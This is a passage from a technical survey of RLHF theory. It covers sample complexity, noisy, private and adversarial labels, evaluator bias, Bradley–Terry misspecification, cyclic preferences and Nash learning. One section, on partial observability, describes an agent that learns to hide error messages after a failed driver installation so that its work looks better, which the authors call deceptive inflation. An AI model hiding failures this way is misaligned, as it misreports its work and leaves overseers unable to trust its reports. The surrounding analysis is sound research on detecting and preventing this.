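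The computation needed depends on the prompts where the base model does worst. Suppose that on a fraction ε of prompts, the base model gives the correct response with probability at most α. To bring the error rate down to about ε, the policy gradient method needs about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² queries to the checker, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the 1/(αγ²) term. If the model does no better than guessing on those prompts, and a response has N tokens with k choices each, then 1/α is k^N, which is about a million for 20 tokens with two choices each.

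This setting requires as many labels as draws, because learning that one response is wrong reveals almost nothing about which one is right. With a linear reward, by contrast, a few labels determine the value of every response.

If the checker instead reports after each token whether the response so far is correct, and makes no mistakes on partial responses, k^N becomes Nk, which is 40 in the same example. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that with an approximate reward model, sampling time can still grow exponentially with the length of the response. This lower bound applies to any method that draws next tokens from the base model and queries the reward model on partial responses.

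Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared the language model Qwen3-8B with its base version on the Math500 benchmark. Post-training raised the likelihood of correct answers except on the hardest problems, where both versions failed completely. This fits the theory, but comparing one pair of models can't establish that poor coverage caused the failures.

### From numerical rewards to comparisons

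Foster and colleagues' theorems assume that the learner receives a numerical reward for each response. SpannerSampling already works with pairs of responses, so only the fitting step has to change for the learner to use comparisons instead. The learner maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood rather than fitting reward differences by least squares. This change multiplies the bound on the number of labels by exp(R_max), the kind of factor that SE-POPO was designed to avoid.

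Coverage is also necessary when the learner sees comparisons instead of rewards. In the hidden-response problem, a learner that sees rewards could simulate a person's choice by flipping a coin weighted by the Bradley–Terry probability. If some algorithm needed only a few draws with comparisons, the learner could run it on these simulated choices, which would contradict the lower bound for rewards.

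### Updating the reward model in one pass

Refitting the reward model takes less compute, but the amount grows during training because online algorithms usually refit to all the comparisons collected so far after every round. Over 10,000 rounds with one new comparison each, a single pass per refit means processing about 50 million comparisons in total, and each refit usually takes several passes.

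*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the refit with an update that uses only the newest comparison. The update uses online mirror descent, which balances the new evidence against a penalty for moving away from the current estimate. The penalty is larger in directions that earlier comparisons measured well, so it summarises the old data. An earlier version of this idea had to solve a small optimisation problem in each round. Li and colleagues approximate the new comparison's loss so that the update has a closed-form solution.

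Time per round and storage then stay constant as comparisons accumulate, whether the learner chooses its questions or learns from users after deployment. In the deployment setting, regret is of order d√(κT), compared with dκ√T for an earlier method that refits every time. The new bound is smaller by a factor of √κ, which is about 150 when κ = 22,000.

"Constant" means only that the cost does not grow with the number of rounds. The summary is a d × d matrix, which has about 17 million entries for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. The method assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features. It reduces the computation needed to learn from each label, but not the number of responses the learner must draw to find a good one.

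### Losing coverage during training

Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee that training will be fast. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the model in the direction that raises its expected reward. PPO and GRPO, both widely used to train language models, are examples. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the expected number of draws until a best response appears, averaged over prompts.

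They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most 6 draws, but REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε. This happens even when the learner computes every gradient exactly, and a KL penalty of any weight towards the base model doesn't prevent it.

This happens because policy gradients favour responses that are already common. In a simple softmax policy with one parameter per response, each step raises a response's parameter in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 10%, a decent one has reward 0.9 and probability 70%, and a bad one has reward 0 and probability 20%. The average reward is 0.73, so the decent response's parameter rises more than four times as fast as the best one's, and the best response initially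 becomes rarer even though the average reward goes up. In Huang and colleagues' construction, the best response becomes exponentially rare, and the learner then hardly ever receives a signal that would make it more common again.

A strong KL penalty would prevent this collapse, but it would keep the policy far from the best one. Huang and colleagues therefore use a strong penalty and periodically reset the reference to the latest policy. If the learner solves each stage exactly, the policy after t stages is the base model tilted by exp(t · r(x, y)/β). Its expected reward is then within β · log(C)/t of the maximum, where C is now their measure of coverage. With β = 1 and C = 10,000, 92 stages bring the shortfall down to about 0.1 or less.

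For linear softmax policies, they prove that a simplified version of PPO with resets needs a number of gradient steps proportional to C/ε³, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the size of the features and rewards. If that factor is 1, this is 10 million steps in the same example. The algorithm draws about d times as many responses as it takes gradient steps.

These guarantees assume the learner trains on the true reward. With a learned reward model, resetting the reference weakens the protection that the KL penalty is meant to give, because each stage can take the policy further from the original model.

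## Labels that are wrong at random, by attack or by systematic bias

The guarantees so far assume that people's answers follow the preference model that the learner fits. Real labels also contain misclicks, spam, shared prejudices and judgements about things the person could not see. A developer can make up for independent errors by collecting more labels, because those errors cancel out, but if the labels are consistently biased, collecting more only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong answer.

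### Random flips

Suppose a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability p, but a slip reverses each recorded answer with probability f, independently of everything else. The learner then sees y₁ win with probability q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

Flips pull every win rate towards 50%. At f = 0.25, a 60% preference looks like a 55% preference.

A learner that knows f can undo this by dividing q − ½ by 1 − 2f, but dividing also magnifies the sampling error. With n answers, the standard error of the estimate of p is √(q(1 − q)/n)/(1 − 2f). In a close comparison, q(1 − q) is about ¼ with or without flips, so the same precision takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels. The factor is 1.6 at f = 0.1, 4 at f = 0.25 and 25 at f = 0.4. At f = 0.5, p can't be estimated from any number of labels because they contain no information about it.

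Flips do more damage in lopsided comparisons. A nearly certain answer has little randomness of its own, so the flips supply most of it. The table shows by how much they multiply the labels needed:

| Reward gap | f = 0.1 | f = 0.25 | f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 4 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 58 |
| 5 | 22 | 114 | 900 |

At a gap of 5, for example, 10% flips raise the 15,000 repeats needed for a standard error of 0.1 to about 330,000.

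To correct for labels flipped at random with probability f, the learner replaces the link function σ with f + (1 − 2f)σ. A developer who fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model instead gets distorted rewards. At f = 0.1, no response appears to win more than 90% of the time, so no directly measured reward gap exceeds log 9, or about 2.2. True gaps of 5 and 10 are measured as 2.14 and 2.20. The better response still wins most of its comparisons, so the ranking is preserved, but the relative sizes of the gaps are distorted, and with them any trade-offs based on the rewards.

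Suppose people compare a middling outcome with a good one that is 2 units better and a bad one that is 5 units worse. A gamble that yields the good outcome with probability 0.65 and the bad one otherwise is worth 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 5 = −0.45 relative to the middling outcome, so the middling outcome is the right choice. But the fitted gaps are 1.42 and −2.14, which give the gamble a value of +0.17 and make it look like the better choice. If f is unknown, the link function is unknown too, with the consequences described earlier.

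*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in popular preference datasets are noise. Random flips at that rate would at least quadruple the number of labels needed, though some of the noise may be disagreement between people.

Their theorem covers DPO and two related training losses. It assumes that the prompts form two clusters in the model's feature space and that the correct preference depends only on the cluster. After a limited number of gradient steps, the model ranks almost every new pair correctly as long as the flip rate f is below ½ by more than about √(log n/n), where n is the number of training pairs. For 10,000 pairs, ignoring constants, that allows flip rates up to 47%. This agrees with the calculation above, since the condition requires (1 − 2f)²n to exceed a multiple of log n. The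 tolerance is so high because each cluster has thousands of labels for the same preference. When the clusters overlap more, the model needs more data to tolerate the same flip rate.

Im and Li also consider people who become less decisive, so that their choice probability is σ(gap/ω) for some ω above 1. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then recovers every reward divided by ω. The ranking and the trade-offs stay correct, but a KL penalty of weight β acts like one of weight ωβ, so the trained policy stays closer to the reference than the developer intended.

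### Flips added for privacy

Sometimes labels are flipped deliberately to protect privacy, because a preference can reveal something personal. In randomised response, a person's device reports the true answer with probability e^s/(e^s + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. Seeing the report changes the odds on the true answer by a factor of at most e^s, so a smaller s gives more privacy. The designer chooses the flip rate, so knows it exactly.

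| Privacy parameter s | Flip rate | Labels needed for a close comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.2 times as many |
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 times as many |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 400 times as many |

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove that the fast rates for the KL-regularised objective survive this procedure. With a fixed dataset that covers the optimal policy, their pessimistic algorithm has a shortfall of order

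log N/(β(1 − 2f)²n),

times a coverage factor and e^(R_max), where N measures the size of the reward class. In effect, n private labels are worth (1 − 2f)²n ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches in n and the privacy level. When the learner collects labels online, regret still grows only logarithmically with T.

The paper's summary gives the rate as 1/((e^s − 1)²n), which is a reasonable approximation only when s is small. At s = 3, it would imply that private labels are more informative than truthful ones. The theorem itself uses the factor (1 − 2f)², which does not have this problem.

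Flipping the label leaves the prompt exposed, and the prompt can contain private details. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) give the example of a 35-year-old engineer who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. They protect the whole record by making only the training of the reward model private. The developer can then use it to re-rank the reference model's responses without revealing anything more about the records.

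In the analysis, privacy adds a separate error term to the usual sampling error. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method did better than existing private methods at every privacy level. Users have to trust the developer with their raw data, which randomised response does not require.

### A limited amount of corruption

An attacker can do more harm than random errors, because an attacker chooses which labels to change. If people prefer A to B 55% of the time, switching 6% of the answers on that pair from A to B makes B appear to be preferred. An attacker who controls 1% of a dataset's labels can decide every comparison on a topic that makes up 1% of the data. Collecting more data helps if the total number of corrupted labels is limited, because the honest labels eventually outweigh them, but not if the attacker's share stays the same.

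*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses learning from preference sources whose total error is limited. In each of T episodes, M sources, which may be annotators, experts or AI judges, compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probability may differ from the correct one, and the difference may depend on everything that has happened so far, but each source's differences add up to at most ω over all episodes. For a source that is off by 10 percentage points in 100 episodes and correct in the rest, the sum is 10.

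Shi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on quantities other than T, M and ω. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order max{√(T/M), ω} on some problem. Adding sources reduces the first term, which comes from chance, but does not reduce the second.

To see why, suppose one policy beats the reference 60% of the time and another beats it 50% of the time, but every source answers as if both won 50% of the time. Each run of the better policy uses up 0.1 of the budget ω, so with ω = 10 the sources can hide the difference for 100 such runs. A learner that has to guess in the meantime runs the worse policy about as often and loses 0.1 each time, or about 10 in total. Extra sources don't help because they can all err in the same direction.

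With T = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 10, the two terms are 50 and 10. Raising M to 100 lowers the first term to 10, and adding more sources after that makes little difference.

A learner that pools all the labels can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a problem on which its regret is of order ω√T, which is 1,000 in this example. Its confidence intervals allow only for random error, so corrupted answers can push the true value outside them, and the optimistic learner then keeps favouring an overrated policy. Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, so a few false answers on unfamiliar trajectories can't move the estimate far. They also review earlier methods that treat corrupted labels as rare outliers, which have guarantees when the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset.

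If ω is fixed, the loss per episode, ω/T, shrinks to zero as T grows. But if every source is off by 5 percentage points in every episode, ω is 0.05T, and the lower bound implies that the average loss can stay of order 0.05 however large T is. This loss is measured in the probability of beating the reference policy, so the loss of reward can be much larger if the reference is weak.

### Bias on a fixed share of prompts

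*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies a persistent bias. A fraction α of prompts are hard, and the learner doesn't know which of two possible worlds it is in, where the worlds have opposite rewards on the hard prompts and the same rewards elsewhere. People's answers deviate from 50:50 by a bias b on hard prompts and are coin flips on the others. Let γ be the average reward lost over all prompts if the learner uses the best policy for the wrong world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and only hard prompts contribute to the loss, so γ is at most α.

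Gaikwad's theorem states that after n rounds, any learner's worst-case shortfall is at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nαD), where D = 4b · atanh(2b).

D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + b and one that lands heads with probability ½ − b. It measures how much one answer on a hard prompt reveals about which world is real. Each round has a hard prompt with probability α, so n rounds provide at most nαD of evidence. By a standard inequality, the learner picks the wrong world with probability at least ¼ · exp(−nαD), and each mistake incurs a loss of γ.

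Gaikwad calls this a finite-sample impossibility, but the exponential works in the learner's favour. Setting the bound equal to a target ε and solving for n gives

n = log(γ/(4ε))/(αD),

so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the target shrinks. With α = 0.01 and b = 0.05, D is about 0.0201. Getting the bound down to γ/400 takes 4.61/0.000201, or about 23,000 rounds, and each further tenfold reduction adds only about 11,500. The size of the bias matters more, because D is about 8b² when b is small. With b = 0.01 the first figure rises to about 576,000.

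In this formula, n counts the prompts that arrive, and only about 230 of the 23,000 are hard. Gaikwad therefore proposes a "calibration oracle" that identifies the hard prompts, so that the learner can ask for labels only on those. The learner then takes a majority vote over log(γ/ε)/(2b²) answers. For the same target, that is about 1,200 labels, though about 120,000 prompts have to arrive to include that many hard ones.

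### When the labels cannot reveal the bias

These calculations require people's answers to look different in the two worlds, but under Gaikwad's definition of the feedback they look the same. People pick the truly better response with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other. Because the better response also switches between worlds, they pick any given response with the same probability in both.

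Suppose the hard prompts are medical questions, and people choose between a confident answer and a cautious one:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly better answer | Confident | Cautious |
| How often people pick the better answer | 55% | 45% |
| How often people pick the confident answer | 55% | 55% |

The learner sees only which answer people pick, and people pick the confident one 55% of the time in both worlds, so the divergence between the labels in the two worlds is zero. Gaikwad's proof instead uses the divergence between 55% and 45%, as if the learner could see whether each choice was right.

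As with the indistinguishable gambles earlier, the learner can only guess, so its worst-case loss is at least γ/2 however many labels it gets. The published lower bound is still correct, but it wrongly suggests that the loss can shrink. The upper bound fails. Knowing which prompts are hard doesn't help, because the majority vote favours the confident answer in both worlds. The figure of 23,000 rounds applies instead when people are right 55% of the time in both worlds, which makes their answers a weak but unbiased signal.

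To tell the worlds apart, the learner needs information from outside the labels, such as a specialist's verdict or a record of what happened to the patient. In this example, very little of it is enough. If specialists are right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority of five verdicts is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a real dataset may contain many biases on different topics, and each needs its own check. Gaikwad suggests estimating the size of the bias from comparisons that someone has adjudicated, which are also the only evidence of its direction. The paper outlines simulations but reports no results from them.

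### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can be biased in this way because they can't see everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand. Some thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

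*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem using the example of an agent that installs graphics drivers by typing commands. If the installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or discard it. Someone who sees no error message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or left the system untouched.

In their model, an evaluator who sees an observation o has a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s behind it. The evaluator values the observation at the expected true return (total reward) G(s) under that belief, and compares two observations by the Bradley–Terry model with these expected values. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns this expected return instead of the true one, and training produces the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

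Suppose the true return is 0 if the agent leaves the system untouched, −1 if the installation fails with a visible error, and −2 if the agent hides the failure. A person who sees an empty log thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing happened, so they value it at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. After a failure, hiding the error message therefore raises the apparent return from −1 to −0.2 but lowers the true return from −1 to −2. People prefer the empty log to the error message 69% of the time, and collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of this figure more precise.

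Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to look good, for example by cluttering its output with long logs. They prove that any policy that looks best but isn't shows at least one of these faults.

A developer who knows what people believe can fit the right model but may still be unable to determine the true returns. Let u be the return for an untouched system and h the return for a hidden failure. The comparisons give one equation for these two unknowns, 0.9u + 0.1h = −0.2. The true values u = 0 and h = −2 satisfy it, but so do u = h = −0.2, which would make hiding the error better than showing it. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty about the returns the ambiguity, and prove that it can be large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

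Another kind of observation can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the log sometimes includes disk usage, and after one such reading the person thinks an untouched system and a hidden failure are equally likely. Their choices show that they value this log at −1, so 0.5u + 0.5h = −1. Together with the first equation, this has the unique solution u = 0 and h = −2. Two logs that lead to sufficiently different beliefs are therefore enough to determine u and h, even if the person never finds out what happened in any single case.

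Lang and Forré give a general condition under which feedback determines the true return. They assume that people judge behaviour by features, such as whether the driver works and whether the agent hid an error, and that the return is a weighted sum of these features. The condition is that the developer knows the belief model and that every set of feature values that can occur is a linear combination of people's beliefs about the available observations. This matters even when people see everything, because someone can read every line of a proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct.

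A small mistake about people's beliefs may do little harm. If the developer assumed 80% instead of 90% for the empty log, the two equations would give u = 0.33 and h = −2.33, so hiding the failure would still look worse than showing it. The error would be larger if both logs led to nearly the same beliefs. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down people's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true belief model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such a model from a language model's internal features, but have not tested this.

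### How much a person can convey

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the person as a communication channel. What the person wants becomes an internal judgement, which becomes an answer, and each step can transmit only a limited amount of information. Suppose there are N equally likely targets, and the learner loses 1 if it picks the wrong one. If an answer carries at most C units of information about the target, the expected loss is at least

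1 − (C + log 2)/log N.

With 1,024 possible targets and one yes-or-no answer, C is at most log 2, so the loss is at least 0.8. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't lower the loss below this limit.

This conclusion depends on the model drawing a new target for each answer, so that earlier answers reveal nothing about the current one. RLHF usually collects many labels about the same reward function, so n answers can carry up to nC, and the bound falls to zero at nine yes-or-no answers. Ten error-free answers are enough to find one target among 1,024, because each can halve the list. For a fixed target, limited capacity therefore slows learning, but stops it only when the answers carry no information about something that matters, such as whether the confident medical answer is the better one.

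### Does any departure from Bradley–Terry cause a jump?

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, May 2026), considers ranking k items from comparisons of random pairs. Let Δ be the smallest reward gap between two items, and let ζ be the largest difference between the true choice probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. Guo claims that about k log k/Δ² comparisons are enough when ζ = 0, but that any positive ζ raises the requirement to about k²/ζ².

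The formula requires more comparisons as the departure ζ shrinks, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Guo estimates that ζ is around 0.08 for real annotators. If better training reduced ζ to 0.01, the formula would require 64 times as many comparisons.

For a fixed number of items, the number of comparisons needed cannot jump at ζ = 0, because if each answer's probability changes by at most ζ, the probability of any result computed from n answers changes by at most nζ. In Guo's simulation with 100 items, 1,847 comparisons were enough when ζ = 0. At ζ = 0.000005, the same method's success rate with 1,847 comparisons would differ by less than one percentage point. For that ζ and k = 100, the formula k²/ζ² gives 4 × 10^14 comparisons.

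In the appendix, Guo also contradicts the claim by stating that the old rate still holds when ζ is below Δ/k. Guo explains elsewhere that the jump occurs in the limit of infinitely many items, but the proof does not establish that either. It derives a lower bound of log k/(4ζ²), then replaces it without justification with k²/ζ², which is nearly 9,000 times larger for 100 items. The derived bound is roughly the number of comparisons needed to detect a preference of 50% + ζ, which is hard to detect under the Bradley–Terry model too. The proof sketch in the main text instead derives a bound proportional to k²ζ²/Δ², which goes to zero with ζ and so implies no jump.

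The simulations suggest that misspecification can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. At ζ = 0.01, the number rose from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500. Both higher figures are about 3.1 comparisons per possible pair, as one might expect if the learner could no longer infer the result of one comparison from others and had to check each pair separately. This supports growth like k² at one value of ζ, but it is not evidence for the factor 1/ζ².

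Guo also recommends a separate reward model over DPO whenever ζ is positive, arguing that a large enough reward model can absorb most of the misfit. Guo assumes that the class of reward functions contains one very close to the truth, but fitting the Bradley–Terry likelihood won't necessarily find it. With two responses, for example, both methods fit the same distorted win rate and end up with the same policy. The largest reward model did beat DPO in Guo's simulations, scoring 0.886 against 0.824 at ζ = 0.1, but Guo's argument doesn't explain why.

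In other recent results, a mismatch adds to the error instead of causing a jump. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees that hold even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, with extra terms for the mismatch. For the logistic loss, the mismatch term is zero if the model is correct and the true reward lies in the learner's class. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) assumes the data follow a Bradley–Terry reward but allows that reward to lie outside the learner's class. Its error bound includes the mean squared difference between the choice probabilities under the target reward and those under the best-fitting reward in the class. A small average mismatch therefore adds only a small term, but more labels do not remove it.

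## Preferences that no single reward explains

Slips, attacks and biases make labels wrong, but even when people answer honestly and know exactly what they want, their answers may fit no single reward function. This happens when majority preferences form a cycle or when different people want different things.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose three groups of people rank three responses to the same prompt:

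| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Most people prefer A to B (65% to 35%), B to C (75% to 25%) and C to A (60% to 40%). Each person's ranking is consistent, but no reward can explain these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). An individual can have cyclic preferences too, as Wang and colleagues note, citing experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969.

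A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such answers. Maximum likelihood adjusts each response's reward until its predicted average win rate equals the observed one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to show that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the fitted model settles disagreements by ranking responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to another response drawn from the data.

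If the three responses are equally common in the data, B comes first, because it wins 55% of its comparisons with the other two. Yet 65% of people prefer A to B. The order also depends on the mix of responses. A comes first if A, B and C make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the data, and C comes first if they make up 60%, 10% and 30%. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not change the order.

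Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, used rewards estimated for groups of respondents to test whether changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking. It could for 306 of 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, including 136 where the top option could change. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

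### The von Neumann winner

Without a reward, "the best policy" needs another definition. A von Neumann winner is a randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy. Formally, it is the policy π that maximises

min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

In the example, the winner gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against an opponent that always gives B, it wins with probability 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.5. It also wins with probability 0.5 against an opponent that always gives A or one that always gives C, so no opponent can do better by mixing the three. The winner gives B least often, even though the reward model ranked B first on balanced data.

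When the number of responses is finite, some policy wins at least half the time in expectation against every other policy. Comparing two policies is a symmetric game in which one side's win is the other's loss, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each side can guarantee itself a win rate of at least one half. If a single response beats every other by majority, the winning policy always gives that response. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery.

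When a Bradley–Terry reward exists and actions have certain outcomes, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest reward. With random outcomes, the two can differ. For example, a gamble might yield 3 units more reward than a sure outcome with probability 0.6 and 10 units less otherwise. The gamble would win 57% of comparisons with the sure outcome, so the von Neumann winner would choose it, even though its expected reward is 2.2 units lower.

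### Learning by playing against a copy

Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a two-player game. Each player acts in its own independent copy of the environment, without seeing the other's. At the end of the episode, a person compares the two trajectories, and the player with the preferred trajectory wins. At an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy, both players use von Neumann winners of the original problem.

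The game is easiest to solve when people care only about the final state, such as whether a robot leaves a room tidy. Each player then receives a reward of 1 or 0 at the last step. The value of a final state depends on the opponent, whose policy keeps changing, so each player runs a reinforcement learning algorithm built for rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes. If each algorithm's regret over K episodes is at most C·K^(1−c), then K = (4C/ε)^(1/c) episodes are enough to produce a policy that wins at least a fraction ½ − ε/2 of its comparisons with any other policy.

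With S states and A actions, a known algorithm has regret of about √(S²AH³K), which leads to

S²AH³/ε²

episodes, up to logarithms, and the same number of comparisons. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 20 million. The bound contains no κ, because the target is a win rate and not a reward. But the learner asks a person in every episode, so it loses the saving in labels that the preference-to-reward interface offers for simple rewards. When transitions and rewards are linear in d features, the bound becomes d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128.

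Preferences over whole trajectories are harder because a good action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the small example has about 10 trillion possible histories of states and actions. Wang and colleagues adapt OMLE, the optimistic algorithm they also use for rewards. The number of comparisons it needs still grows like 1/ε², multiplied by measures of how complex the environment and the preference function are. However, the algorithm has to keep every model that fits the data and find an equilibrium that is optimistic over all of them, and Wang and colleagues claim computational efficiency only for preferences over final states.

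### Nash learning for language models

Munos, Valko and colleagues brought this game to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random annotator prefers the first. Two policies then play against each other, each with a KL penalty. The first policy's payoff is

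P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy is the usual exponential tilt of the reference, with the probability of beating that opponent in place of the reward. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

π⋆(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y beats π⋆ | x)/β).

For the cycle above, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the penalised policy gives A 44% of the time, B 32% and C 24%. It gives B more often than the von Neumann winner does, and A and C less often. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this distortion with an algorithm that approaches the unpenalised equilibrium exponentially fast after an initial phase. The guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. Most possible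 texts are bad responses, and a single response that loses to all the others violates this condition.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much data the penalised game needs. On a fixed dataset, its pessimistic learner evaluates each policy against its worst opponent under the worst preference function that still fits the data. The learner comes within ε of the equilibrium value after about C · log N/ε² comparisons, where N is the number of candidate preference functions and C measures coverage. The data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent. In the cycle, for instance, data that never compared option A with option C could not show that A has a weakness.

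Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets meet this requirement. They cite a training run in which the policy raised the probability of its responses by an average factor of more than e^25 (about 72 billion). They therefore recommend collecting comparisons during training. Greedy sampling keeps its logarithmic regret in that setting too.

They also trained a reward model and a preference model on the same data, both starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On the reasoning part of a standard test, the preference model picked the better response 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. Their results on the other parts were similar. The reasoning part covers mathematics and coding, where preferences have little reason to be cyclic. The preference model probably did better there because it takes both responses as input together, so the gain is weak evidence that cycles matter in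 practice.

### People with different rewards

Disagreement among users causes problems even when their preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose an assistant can present some figures as a table or as plain text. For 60% of users, the table is worth 2 and the text 0. The other 40% use screen readers, and for them the text is worth 5 and the table 0. Averaged over all users, the table is worth 1.2 and the text 2.0.

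The first group chooses the table 88% of the time and the second group 0.7% of the time, so the table wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 53% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives the table a reward 0.12 higher than the text's and therefore ranks the worse response first. This happens because the logistic curve is flat near its ends, so the extra strength of the second group's preference has little effect on how often that group chooses the text.

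Neither more answers nor a different algorithm would help, because a population in which everybody finds the table 0.12 better would produce exactly the same 53%, and for that population the table is the right choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot in general determine which response has the highest average reward.

Pooling also favours responses that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of users want long summaries, a third want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. The average reward is 1.33 for both long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either, so DPO ranks them first.

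### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by distortion. With unlimited data, a method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method returns. In the table example the ratio is 2.0/1.2 = 1.67. The paper assumes that each person answers by their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and R_max. Adding a constant to every utility would change the ratio, so it is meaningful only if 0 has a fixed meaning, such as the utility of a useless response.

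All their bounds involve the quantity

D = (R_max/2) · (1 + e^(−R_max))/(1 − e^(−R_max)),

which is 1.08 for R_max = 1, 2.5 for 5 and 5.0 for 10.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D², and at least about R_max when R_max is large | Can grow exponentially with R_max |

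The limit caps the policy's divergence from the reference, and the upper bound for Nash learning carries over to the usual penalty.

An example with R_max = 5 shows why no method can beat D. Suppose 1% of people value one special response at 5 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 99% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.02. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every comparison comes out 50:50. The special response has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons don't reveal which response it is, and with many responses a guess will almost always miss it.

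The upper bound for Nash learning has a short proof. For utilities u and v between 0 and R_max, the logistic curve satisfies

σ(u − v) − ½ ≤ u/4 − ℓv, where ℓ = (σ(R_max) − ½)/R_max.

Here ¼ is the curve's slope at zero and ℓ is its average slope from zero to R_max. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so averaging the inequality over people and responses gives 0 ≤ W/4 − ℓW⋆, where W and W⋆ are the average utilities of the Nash policy and the best one. So W⋆/W is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. In the table example, Nash learning also picks the table, and the theorem only limits the loss to a factor of 2.5.

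The RLHF policy comes with no such guarantee against the best policy. A high Borda score means only that a response does well against the responses in the data, and the proof has to apply the inequality twice, which gives D². With a KL limit, the data may say little about the choice that the policy still has to make. An example with R_max = 10 shows how bad this can get:

| Response | Value to almost everyone | Value to one person in 5,000 | Average |
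|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| c | 10 | 0 | 10 |

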